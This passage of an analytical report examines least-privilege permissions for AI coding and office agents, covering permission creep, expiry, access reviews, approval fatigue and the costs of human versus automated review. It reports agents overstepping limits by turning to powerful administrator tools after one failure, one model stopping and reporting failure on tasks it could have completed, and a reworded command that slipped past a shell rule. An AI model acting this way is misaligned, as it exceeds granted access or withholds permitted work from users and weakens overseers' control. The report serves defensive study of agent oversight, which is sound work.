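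Instructing models to prefer minimal privileges helped, but less once tools had started to fail. Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers showed models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them for turning to powerful ones too early. Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary privilege use fell to 27.0%, which is still high. Its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool use barely changed.

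In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues tried a cheaper remedy on the same 544 scenarios, which also tests part of the idea behind elastic least privilege. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10", and enforced nothing. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the eight models they tested, were:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Completed the task | Completed it without a powerful tool |
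| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra information | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 93.0% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 90.4% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the rate at which the model used powerful tools early, but mostly by delaying their use. The model tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, even though any ordinary tool would have worked on a second try. The instruction did more to prevent this, probably because it told the model to retry. Labels that gave each tool's response time did not reduce early use for any model, so the effect came from the information about privilege, not the extra text.

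With no extra information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0%. A deployer who looked only at its use of powerful tools would think it the best of the eight models, and might be disappointed by how few tasks it completed.

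The simulated tools always fail once, which exaggerates how often this problem would occur. When no tools failed, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1% of scenarios. But real services do fail, and an agent's request for more access just after a failure is weak evidence that it needs that access. A reviewer should first check whether the agent has retried. Usage logs are also weak evidence of need. A deployer who limits permissions to those the agent has used, as AWS suggests, would keep the administrator's enrolment tool.

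### Which needs are predictable

The permissions a task needs are easiest to predict when the request names the action and the things it affects, or gives a rule for finding those things. Paying a bill and commenting on a particular issue are examples. Routine jobs should also be fairly predictable, since the deployer can look at what earlier runs required.

Forecasts are much less reliable when the instructions are in a document the agent hasn't read yet, or when the job is to investigate something, such as why customers are cancelling. In the Progent example, the request showed only that the agent would have to find an email.

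Coding tasks fall in between. For the invoice agent, a deployer can foresee the edits and test runs but not the need for a newer tax library. Deployers can often predict what a task will not need more easily than what it will. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the developer's task, so that an agent fixing a failing test does not get write access to the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases software. A deployer can follow that advice without knowing how the agent will fix the test.

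The methods above are also harder to apply to a coding agent. A rule about bank transfers can check the recipient and the amount, but a rule about shell commands is easy to get around, as the reworded `git push` showed. Software documentation often contains commands the developer would want the agent to run, which makes planted commands harder to spot. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding*, nobody has tested how well runtime policy checks work in software repositories. The encouraging results come mostly from office work, banking, travel and shopping tasks.

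### What the tests do not measure together

The three systems with experimental results report quite different things:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Interruptions for the user | Overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progent on AgentDojo | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | About as many as without it | 6% of policy updates would need approval | Not in the main results |
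| PAuth | None of 634 calls ran without asking the user | All 100 after rewording | 29 of 100 tasks with their original wording | $0.002 to $0.038 per task |
| Causal gating at λ = 2 | None | All 182 | Not measured | 17% more tokens than a filter that ignores risk |

None of the main results gives the added delay in seconds. A user would notice the delay, particularly with Progent, where a model may redraft the policy after a tool call.

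The security figures also mean less when the user is interrupted often, because PAuth counts an attack as stopped when it asks the user about it. If an agent does 50 tasks a day and 29% of them lead to a question, as with the original wording, the user gets at least 14 questions a day about legitimate work. When an attack triggers another question, the user may well approve it out of habit, and the attack would then succeed even though the benchmark counts it as stopped.

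To compare these systems, a deployer would need four figures from the same set of realistic tasks: the share of attacks that succeed after users have answered the system's questions, the share of legitimate actions refused, the number of questions per task, and the time added. A system can do well on one of these by doing badly on another. For example, a system that asks about every action would stop every attack if its users never made a mistake, but those users would have to do much of the agent's work.

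## Are permissions withdrawn once they have been granted?

An agent may stop needing a permission, and someone then has to remove it. Both approaches depend on this removal. A restriction-first deployer who grants access on request and never removes it will eventually have an agent with broad access. An incident-driven deployer plans to tighten access later, and that plan fails if nobody does it.

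### Why access accumulates

People complain about a missing permission but seldom notice an unnecessary one. Saltzer and Schroeder used this difference to argue for refusing access by default, but it also means that almost all the pressure on a running system is to grant more access. As Oso puts it, "more access shows up automatically while less access requires an explicit decision". Every tool a team connects to an agent adds to what the agent can do, even if the team thinks of it only as a new feature.

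Removing a permission is also risky for the person who does it. Suppose the invoice team wants to replace its shared database token with a read-only one. A colleague's script may use the same token to write a monthly report, and the team will find out only when the report fails. Whoever made the change will get the blame for that failure, but no credit for any accident the change prevents.

This kind of sharing is common. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), joint research with Oso, companies manage over 80% of access to their online business applications through static profiles, which are bundles of permissions set up once and expanded over the years. Taking a permission out of a profile removes it for everyone with that profile. Agents often share accounts too. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish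 AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 43% said their organisations' agents rely on shared service accounts, which are meant for software instead of people.

Making it harder to add permissions can backfire. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) noted in *Android Permissions Demystified* that Android would not update an app automatically if the new version requested more permissions. This gave developers a reason to request permissions before they needed them.

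### Android apps

Felt and colleagues built a tool called Stowaway to test whether Android developers followed least privilege. It works out the permissions an app's code could use and compares them with those the app requests. They found that about a third of 940 apps were over-privileged, most by only one permission. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 7% of the tool's warnings were wrong.

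Much of the excess came from confusion. For example, 81% of the apps that needlessly requested the camera permission took pictures by opening the phone's own camera app, which doesn't require it. But some permissions were leftovers. Developers had forgotten to remove one normally used only for testing, and 8% of the over-privileged apps requested location permissions that Android had retired in 2008. The study looked at each app once, so it can't show how much of the excess had built up over time.

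A year later, Wei, Gomez and colleagues, in *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions, covering at least three years for each app. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Changes to Android itself explained less than 3% of these additions and removals.

Many of the added permissions presumably served new features, so the figures on unused permissions are better evidence of creep. Wei and colleagues ran Stowaway on every version and found that 19.6% of the apps became over-privileged, 25.2% started and stayed over-privileged, and 11.6% started over-privileged but later dropped the unnecessary permissions. Roughly a third of the apps that began with unnecessary permissions therefore got rid of them. Facebook's app, for instance, added many sensitive permissions early on and later removed many of them. Developers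 do withdraw permissions, but not as often as they add them.

### Automated jobs on GitHub

Parkinson and colleagues claim that least privilege is rarely achieved. They cite one study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged, and another in which identities in cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They quote both figures accurately, but the original studies show something slightly different from what a reader might assume.

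A GitHub workflow is an automated job that runs when something happens in a code repository, such as testing the code after each change. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows. GitHub gave every workflow permission to change the repository unless the developer specified otherwise. Developers specified permissions in only about 900 workflows (0.2%), and chose read-only access in 62% of those.

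The 99.8% therefore counts workflows whose developers left the default alone. It doesn't show that those workflows had no use for write access. The sample left out repositories whose workflows neither changed the repository nor used GitHub's APIs, so it probably contained unusually many workflows that needed write access. The figure is still strong evidence that people keep whatever access a product gives them at the start.

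Developers have since tightened some of this access. *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Huang and Lin) compared 18,938 workflows from popular, active projects in December 2022 and September 2024. The share that specified no permissions fell from 84.7% to 74.9% while GitHub was promoting better security practices. At that pace, it would take another 13 years for all of the workflows to specify permissions.

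Some excess permissions remain even when developers follow the advice. *Granite* (2025) explains that this is because GitHub applies permissions to a whole workflow or job, so each step in a job also holds permissions that only other steps need. In one example, a step that lists changed files can also write to pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Attackers compromised the real file-listing component used in this example in March 2025.

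### Cloud accounts and business applications

The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which covers over 500 risk assessments of organisations using Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. More than half of the identities (accounts belonging to people or software) were "super admins" with access to everything, and the clouds offered over 40,000 permissions between them. An administrator could use 400 different permissions, far more than most jobs require, and still have used only 1% of 40,000. The figure may therefore reflect how many accounts had full administrative rights more than how permissions build up.

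Microsoft also found that over 60% of identities had not used any of their permissions in the previous 90 days, which is better evidence that permissions stay in place after they stop being used. Over 80% of identities belonging to software were inactive, twice the share in 2021. These figures may overstate the problem, because Microsoft was selling a product that finds and removes unused permissions, and organisations that sign up for an assessment may have worse problems than average.

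The gap between permissions granted and permissions used doesn't seem to have closed, although Microsoft's measures changed too much to show a trend. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) found that identities overall used 2% of their permissions in 2023.

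More recent research by Cyera and Oso covered 2.4 million workers over 90 days and found that 96% of permissions went unused. In most applications, only 4% of workers did anything, and they used 17% of their permissions. Most of the unused access must therefore have belonged to people who never opened the application. An organisation could close those accounts with little disruption, but would need to take much more care when trimming active users' access.

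Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) probably also understates how much unneeded data people can access, because it counts someone who can read 500 sales records and opens one as having used 100% of that permission.

### Agents and their connectors

Researchers have few direct measurements of how agents' permissions change over months of real use. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 74% of respondents said agents often receive more access than necessary, and a third did not know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials. These answers are opinions, and Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

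Some studies look at connectors, the plugins that link a model to outside tools. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) analysed 2,562 MCP connectors and found that 1,438 called network functions and 1,237 called functions that control system resources. These counts show that connectors use powerful functions, but not that they hold permissions they don't need. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, describes connectors that request more access as developers add features and keep that access after developers remove them. It doesn't report how common this is.

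Tools for revoking access also seem scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found only a few recent works that deal directly with permissions. These works offer ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them during use or make them expire over time. An agent that starts afresh for each task loses its permissions between tasks, but one that keeps its memory and settings may go on using a permission after the user's consent has lapsed.

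*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) tests how quickly saved approvals build up in coding agents. The researchers took harmless tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and recorded the approvals that would remain after an agent had done h of them. They then tried new actions that had not contributed to those approvals. The measure is

CHE(h) = Pr[the action runs without asking after h tasks | it would not have run without asking at the start].

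For example, if a new installation would stop 100 of the actions and 30 of those run without a prompt after 20 tasks, the exposure is 30%. Leaving out actions that never needed approval isolates the effect of the saved approvals.

The exposure grew differently under the four permission systems tested, depending on how broadly each system reused an approval and how closely new actions resembled old ones. It grew similarly under Codex and OpenCode, another coding agent, even though one has nominally more specific rules than the other. A narrow rule may therefore offer less protection than it appears to if the agent's work is repetitive. Users want some of this accumulation, since they save approvals to avoid answering the same question twice.

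*CreepScope* (2026) separates access an agent never needed from access it has finished using. It replays 12 fixed workflows under different permission policies and counts capability-steps, each of which is one capability available for one step. An agent that uses the database only in step 3 of 10 but keeps access until the end adds seven capability-steps of stale access.

All three policies with lasting grants left an average of 13 capability-steps of stale access per workflow. Full access added another 91 for capabilities the workflow never required. In this test, granting only the necessary capabilities would have removed about seven eighths of the useless access under full access, but none of the stale access. Permissions that expired after each step eliminated the stale access.

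### The rules people write for coding agents

The best evidence about agents in everyday use comes from Claude Code's settings files. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. It said 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter, such as Python.

An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that allows every Python command permits almost anything the user's account can do. The invoice developer might add such a rule to stop Claude Code from asking about each test run. The agent could then write a Python program that deletes customer records and run it under the same rule.

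Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that effectively allows everything. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of all users wrote such a rule. Even 24% is high for a product that asks permission by default.

The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This is consistent with people continuing to add rules and seldom deleting them, although Anthropic gives no figures on deletions. 62% of users had either switched off permission prompts at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off, which means the user granted access all at once rather than gradually.

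OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, who presumably understand the risks better than most users. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April 2026 that a "sizable minority" of internal users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its protections switched off.

Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, but Anthropic says they stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer who leaves auto mode to get past one blocked action could therefore reactivate a Python rule they wrote months earlier and forgot.

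### How creep affects each approach

Creep weakens the case for a minimal start, because the start matters less as time passes. Suppose a restriction-first team gives an agent 5 permissions and adds two a month as needs arise. An incident-driven team starts with 40 and removes two a year after accidents. The number of permissions each agent holds then depends heavily on how many the restriction-first team removes:

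| Policy | At the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restriction-first, no removals | 5 | 29 | 53 |
| Restriction-first, removals at the rate in Wei and colleagues' Android apps | 5 | 24 | 43 |
| Restriction-first, a tenth of permissions removed each month | 5 | 16 | 19 |
| Incident-driven, two removals a year | 40 | 38 | 36 |

Without removals, the restriction-first agent holds fewer permissions for about 16 months and more after that. If the team removes a tenth of the agent's permissions each month, the total levels off at 20, where the two added each month equal the two removed. The total would also level off at 20 if the agent had started with 40.

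These numbers are invented, and the comparison favors the incident-driven team because it ignores the new tools that team's agent would probably gain. Permissions also differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A team that grants 20 permissions to read documentation but still withholds write access to the customer database has kept most of the benefit of starting with minimal permissions.

Creep is a more serious problem for the incident-driven approach because it relies entirely on removing access. An accident gives a team a reason to remove the permission that caused it, but not to review the others. An unused permission can't cause an accident until an agent or an attacker uses it, so an incident-driven team may leave most of its excess access in place indefinitely. The slow progress on GitHub suggests that general warnings don't make up for this.

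AI agents may make unused permissions more dangerous. Cyera argues that these permissions did little harm when only people held them, because people work slowly and stick to their routines, whereas an agent can use everything its account allows. Companies that sell access controls have a commercial interest in this argument, but the tests in which models turned to an administrator's tool after one temporary error give it some support. A company that lets an agent use an employee's account gives it all of the employee's permissions, including the forgotten ones.

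### Expiry

Automatic expiry is the most promising remedy because permissions end by default, so nobody has to decide that removing one is safe. Nothing happens when an unneeded permission expires, and if the agent still needs it, the next refusal alerts someone. Just-in-time grants work this way, and Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can already issue tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories.

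*CreepScope* also tested expiry against an attacker. The capability the attacker wanted was still available in every run with lasting permissions and in none where permissions expired after each step. This result follows almost directly from the set-up, since the workflows were fixed and an expired permission can't be used. The test doesn't show whether an agent that chose its own actions would finish as much work, or how often it would have to ask for permission again.

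Expiry works much less well if people have to carry it out. Microsoft advised organisations in 2023 to replace their access keys every 90 days, but found that over 45% of organisations using Amazon's cloud had keys that nobody had replaced for at least six months.

### Trimming unused permissions

Another remedy is to record which permissions an agent uses and remove the rest. Oso suggests that a system first recommend reductions to a person, then make low-risk ones automatically, such as removing an unused tool. Changes that could break a workflow would still need approval. Cyera would start with permissions to modify, delete and export data, since these can do the most damage.

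Trimming will sometimes remove a permission that the agent needs only rarely. If the invoice agent uses a permission on one day a year, for the annual accounts, any given 90-day period has about a 75% chance of not including that day. A team that trims after 90 days without use would have to restore the permission every year. That may be acceptable if restoring it takes ten minutes, but not if the permission is for an emergency repair.

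There is little evidence on how well trimming unused permissions works. Microsoft's 2023 report and Oso's 2026 report both recommend it and describe products that help with it, but neither compares the same organisations before and after trimming. They show that organisations have plenty of unused access, but not that they can remove it without breaking anything.

### Access reviews

In an access review, a responsible person periodically checks who holds which permissions and removes those that nobody can justify. This can catch problems that usage records miss, such as an agent that regularly uses its access for a cancelled project. Oso suggests asking whether an agent would keep its access if the company revoked its user's access. If so, the agent could keep reading customer records after the employee who set it up has left.

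The amount of work is a serious obstacle to withdrawing permissions. Cyera and Oso's data covers 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 per worker. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each would need about two hours per worker, and five seconds isn't enough to find out what removing a permission would break. Reviewing whole profiles is much faster but leaves the unnecessary permissions inside them.

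Reviewers also need the owners of a system to respond. Koishybayev and colleagues contacted the owners of 333 repositories that seemed to expose passwords or other credentials in their workflow files. Only 11 confirmed an accidental leak and fixed it. Most didn't answer, and a few said they had exposed the credential on purpose. Huang and Lin got a better response when they sent about 40 security reports to developers. Some developers updated their workflows, but Huang and Lin don't say how many.

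Reviews are more practical if expiry has removed most of the temporary access. Parkinson and colleagues warn that an agent's baseline of permanent permissions can still grow through additions that each seem reasonable, so the agent's owner should review them together. For the invoice agent, the team could let each saved rule expire after 30 days without use, refuse rules that cover a whole interpreter, and focus its reviews on the few permissions that allow changes outside the repository.

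## What restriction costs in delay, output and attention

A restriction delays work and takes up people's attention mainly when the agent has to keep stopping to ask for permission. In the OpenAI snapshot of 10,000 actions described earlier, the agent completed 9,280 inside the sandbox without asking anyone. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval, but only three did with Auto-review.

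A drop from 720 interruptions to three is a 240-fold reduction, in line with the roughly 200-fold fall in stops that Trębacz and colleagues report for Auto-review. They call the snapshot illustrative and say the ratios depend on the work, the environment and the sandbox settings. An agent that constantly needs the network would make many more requests.

Much of the delay blamed on restriction therefore comes from asking for approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presented Claude Code's new sandboxing as a way to make the agent safer and less dependent on approval prompts. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a summary of Anthropic's later work, puts the reduction at 84%.

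### How long an agent waits

Software that follows fixed rules can check an action almost instantly. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) measured a median of 53 milliseconds per check on a server, excluding network time.

A reviewing model is slower than fixed checks. The one in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) took 1.57 seconds to review each step, while the agent took 3.75 seconds per step. Designers can save most of this time by using the model only for unclear cases. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a model's judgement takes 1.2 seconds, but fixed checks settle all but 3.1% of decisions, so the average run takes 0.073 seconds longer. *ToolFence* (2026) also tries fixed checks first, but its average task time still rose from 6.31 to 10.3 seconds.

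Delays can be longer on coding tasks. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which has a model judge sensitive requests to the operating system, raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%. It called the model about eight times per task, so each decision added roughly six seconds. A competing system called a model 64 times per task and took more than four times as long as an unsupervised agent.

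People can also decide quickly if they are already looking at the screen. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. Those who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 requests, about eight seconds each.

The wait is much longer when nobody is there to answer. Four of the five agent products tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) wait indefinitely for a reply. If the invoice agent asks at 6 p.m. to download a tax library and the developer returns at 9 a.m., the work is held up for 15 hours by a decision that takes eight seconds.

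Researchers have measured the speed of reviewing models far more often than the time agents spend waiting for people to grant access. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it was asking for missing credentials or access 12% of the time, and for approval another 11%.

The closest figures for how long agents wait for human approval come from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. Reading finished code takes longer than answering a permission request, so these figures probably overstate the usual wait for an approval. Yu and colleagues suspect that growing backlogs caused most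 of the increase, and a security team approving requests from hundreds of agents could also fall behind.

### Whether looser permissions increase output

Anthropic says that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests, which it plausibly attributes to longer uninterrupted work. Nuro, a customer, runs research agents overnight that return finished pull requests by morning. They could not do this if they had to wait for approval during the night.

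But users chose whether to adopt auto mode, and those who did may have been more productive anyway. Suppose heavy users ship 20 pull requests a month and light users ship 12. If 60% of adopters are heavy users, compared with 20% of everyone else, adopters will average 16.8 pull requests and the others 13.6. Adopters would ship 24% more even if auto mode had no effect.

These numbers are invented, but adopters probably differ from other users. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. To isolate the effect of auto mode, a company could assign it to randomly chosen teams and compare their output with other teams' output.

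The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure of output because it doesn't show how many were useful or how much work they made for reviewers. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analysed real coding sessions, found about 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote all the code, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together. The people who left all the writing to the agent may have had less skill or easier projects, so this comparison has the same weakness as Anthropic's.

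Developers' impressions of their own speed are unreliable. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, but they had taken 19% longer. The trial used tools from early 2025, so its estimate of the slowdown is out of date, but people could still misjudge their speed in the same way.

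A company could lose more if strict limits lead it to do without agents altogether. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study at Microsoft in which developers merged more pull requests after adopting command-line agents. Anthropic says in its post on containing Claude that wider access has made its own staff more productive, though it gives no figure for the gain. It adds that the loss from not deploying agents grows as they become more capable.

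### What wrong refusals cost

When an automated reviewer wrongly denies an action, the disruption is usually small. Anthropic says the agent typically has to retry once. At OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of all denials.

It is harder to tell how many denials are false. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, has had at least one denial in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at the false-denial rate of 0.4% per action that Anthropic measured on its own traffic, a session with 26 actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false denial, so false denials alone could account for Gusto's figure.

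The seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot are similarly ambiguous. Auto-review refused 0.9% of the requests that employees had approved, and 0.9% of 720 is about 6.5. Employees may have approved some requests they shouldn't have, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

People also wrongly refuse actions. Yan's participants refused about 6% of the actions their assistant needed for its assigned tasks when they had to decide on every action, and about 3% when a model approved some of the actions for them.

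### How much attention people pay

Employees tolerate only so much inconvenience from security rules before they start to ignore or evade them, a limit that Beautement, Sasse and Wonham called a compliance budget in 2008. Salerno and colleagues summarise studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them. They also cite research which found that people pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times.

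This also happens with agents, where people call it approval fatigue. Anthropic measured it by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not why. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the dangerous command never ran.

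The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining cases follow from those numbers:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
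| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers would have added little as a second check on the classifier. They caught only about 5% of the commands it missed, so a tester who checked everything it had allowed would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, an agent under manual approval would reach its fiftieth prompt after about 700 actions.

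The study probably underestimates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no customers or code of their own to lose and may have wanted to finish quickly. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline during a session was measured across different people. Anthropic was testing its own product, against commands obvious enough to count as "clearly dangerous". Its classifier missed 17% of the real overeager actions described earlier. Simon Willison, who blogs about language models, accepted that people tire of confirming actions but pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

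Even so, the classifier would still be well ahead if the 13.6% were much too low. If people were careful enough with their own systems to catch four times as much, they would catch 54%.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic says a rate this high suggests that many users click without reading. But a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.99% of requests if only one in 10,000 were harmful. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention, because users should have refused them.

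Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they think it is dangerous. Claude Code users in *SWE-chat* pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. People seem to pay more attention to whether the agent is doing the right work than to whether a particular command is safe.

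Developers' own accounts support this. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who read code carefully therefore don't seem to review commands more carefully, even though a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

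Warning people about the risks may not help much either. Among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness clearly wasn't enough to make these developers review actions closely, though it probably doesn't make people careless.

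In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The testers' results suggest that some of the 47.7% overestimate how carefully they read. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence in 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident.

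The prompts themselves are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

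Better prompts might help people block far more overreach. Yan's participants, who read plain-language descriptions such as a request to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assistant's task, over four times the testers' rate. But seven of their 18 requests were overreach, which frequently reminded them to stay alert, while a developer might see thousands of harmless requests before a harmful one.

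Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's study. Participants who first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those who decided on every action. But the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

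Attention also declines over months. Yu and colleagues found that approval rates for agents' pull requests rose from 30.1% in reviewers' earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of reviewers' reviews. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall. But the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

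Supervising agents takes effort even when people do it badly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Experienced Claude Code users may be putting their effort where it is more useful. They approve more actions automatically than new users do, but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Interrupting works well when an agent is heading in the wrong direction, but it comes too late when a single action does the damage.

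### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. It had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

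These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of using either mode. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions in each mode, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so manual approval would be slightly safer. If the systems flag both modes equally often, auto mode is much safer.

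Users also choose their mode, and may prefer manual approval on live systems, where mistakes are more serious. The comparison therefore adds some support to the tester study, but is much weaker evidence than a trial that assigned modes at random.

### When human review is worth its cost

A deployer can combine these costs in a simple formula:

cost = delay + false denials + missed harm

Suppose an agent makes n requests. Let c be the cost of the delay for each review, f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, and d the cost of each such refusal. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, q the share of harmful requests that the reviewer catches, and H the cost of a harmful action that runs. Since harmful requests are rare, the total is approximately

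n × [c + f × d + p × (1 − q) × H].

Without any review the cost is n × p × H. Review is therefore cheaper when

H > (c + f × d) / (p × q).

This example uses the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot and assumes that one request in 10,000 is harmful, that there are no false denials, and that each human review causes $1 of delay, equal to 48 seconds of a developer's time at $75 an hour. Reviewing all 720 requests would cost $720. On average, they would include 0.072 harmful requests, and a reviewer with the testers' 13.6% catch rate would stop about 0.0098 harmful requests. Review would therefore save money only if a harmful action costs more than $720 / 0.0098, or about $73,500. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold would be $10,000.

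Only the number of requests and the catch rate come from published figures, and the result changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row below changes only what it names:

| Assumption | Human review pays if a harmful action costs more than |
| --- | --- |
| Original example, 13.6% caught | $73,500 |
| 100% caught | $10,000 |
| 59.6% caught, as in Yan's study | $16,800 |
| 5% caught, as after 50 or more prompts | $200,000 |
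| Each review takes eight seconds and costs $0.17 | $12,500 |
| The reviewer refuses 6% of harmless requests, at $10 each | $118,000 |
| One request in 720 is harmful | $5,300 |
| One request in a million is harmful | $7.4 million |

The row with one harmful request in 720 corresponds to one harmful action among all 10,000 actions, if the sandbox stops that action from running without approval. A good sandbox lets most harmless actions run without approval, so the actions that still need approval should be more dangerous than average.

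In the earlier example of a misused database token, cleanup takes 500 hours, or $37,500 at $75 an hour. Under the original assumptions, a perfect reviewer would be worth the delay for the invoice agent, but a reviewer only as attentive as the testers would not be.

An automated reviewer does much better in this calculation. If it catches 89% of harmful requests, costs one cent per review, and refuses 0.9% of harmless requests at $1 each, it pays for itself when a harmful action costs more than about $210. Replacing it with a perfect human reviewer would make sense only if a harmful action cost more than about $89,000. If a person as attentive as the testers also checked everything the automated reviewer allowed, the six extra catches in 1,053 would justify the delay only for harmful actions costing more than about $1.8 million.

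These thresholds are based on average costs, so a company that could not survive losing its customer database should adopt careful review well before the averages favour it.

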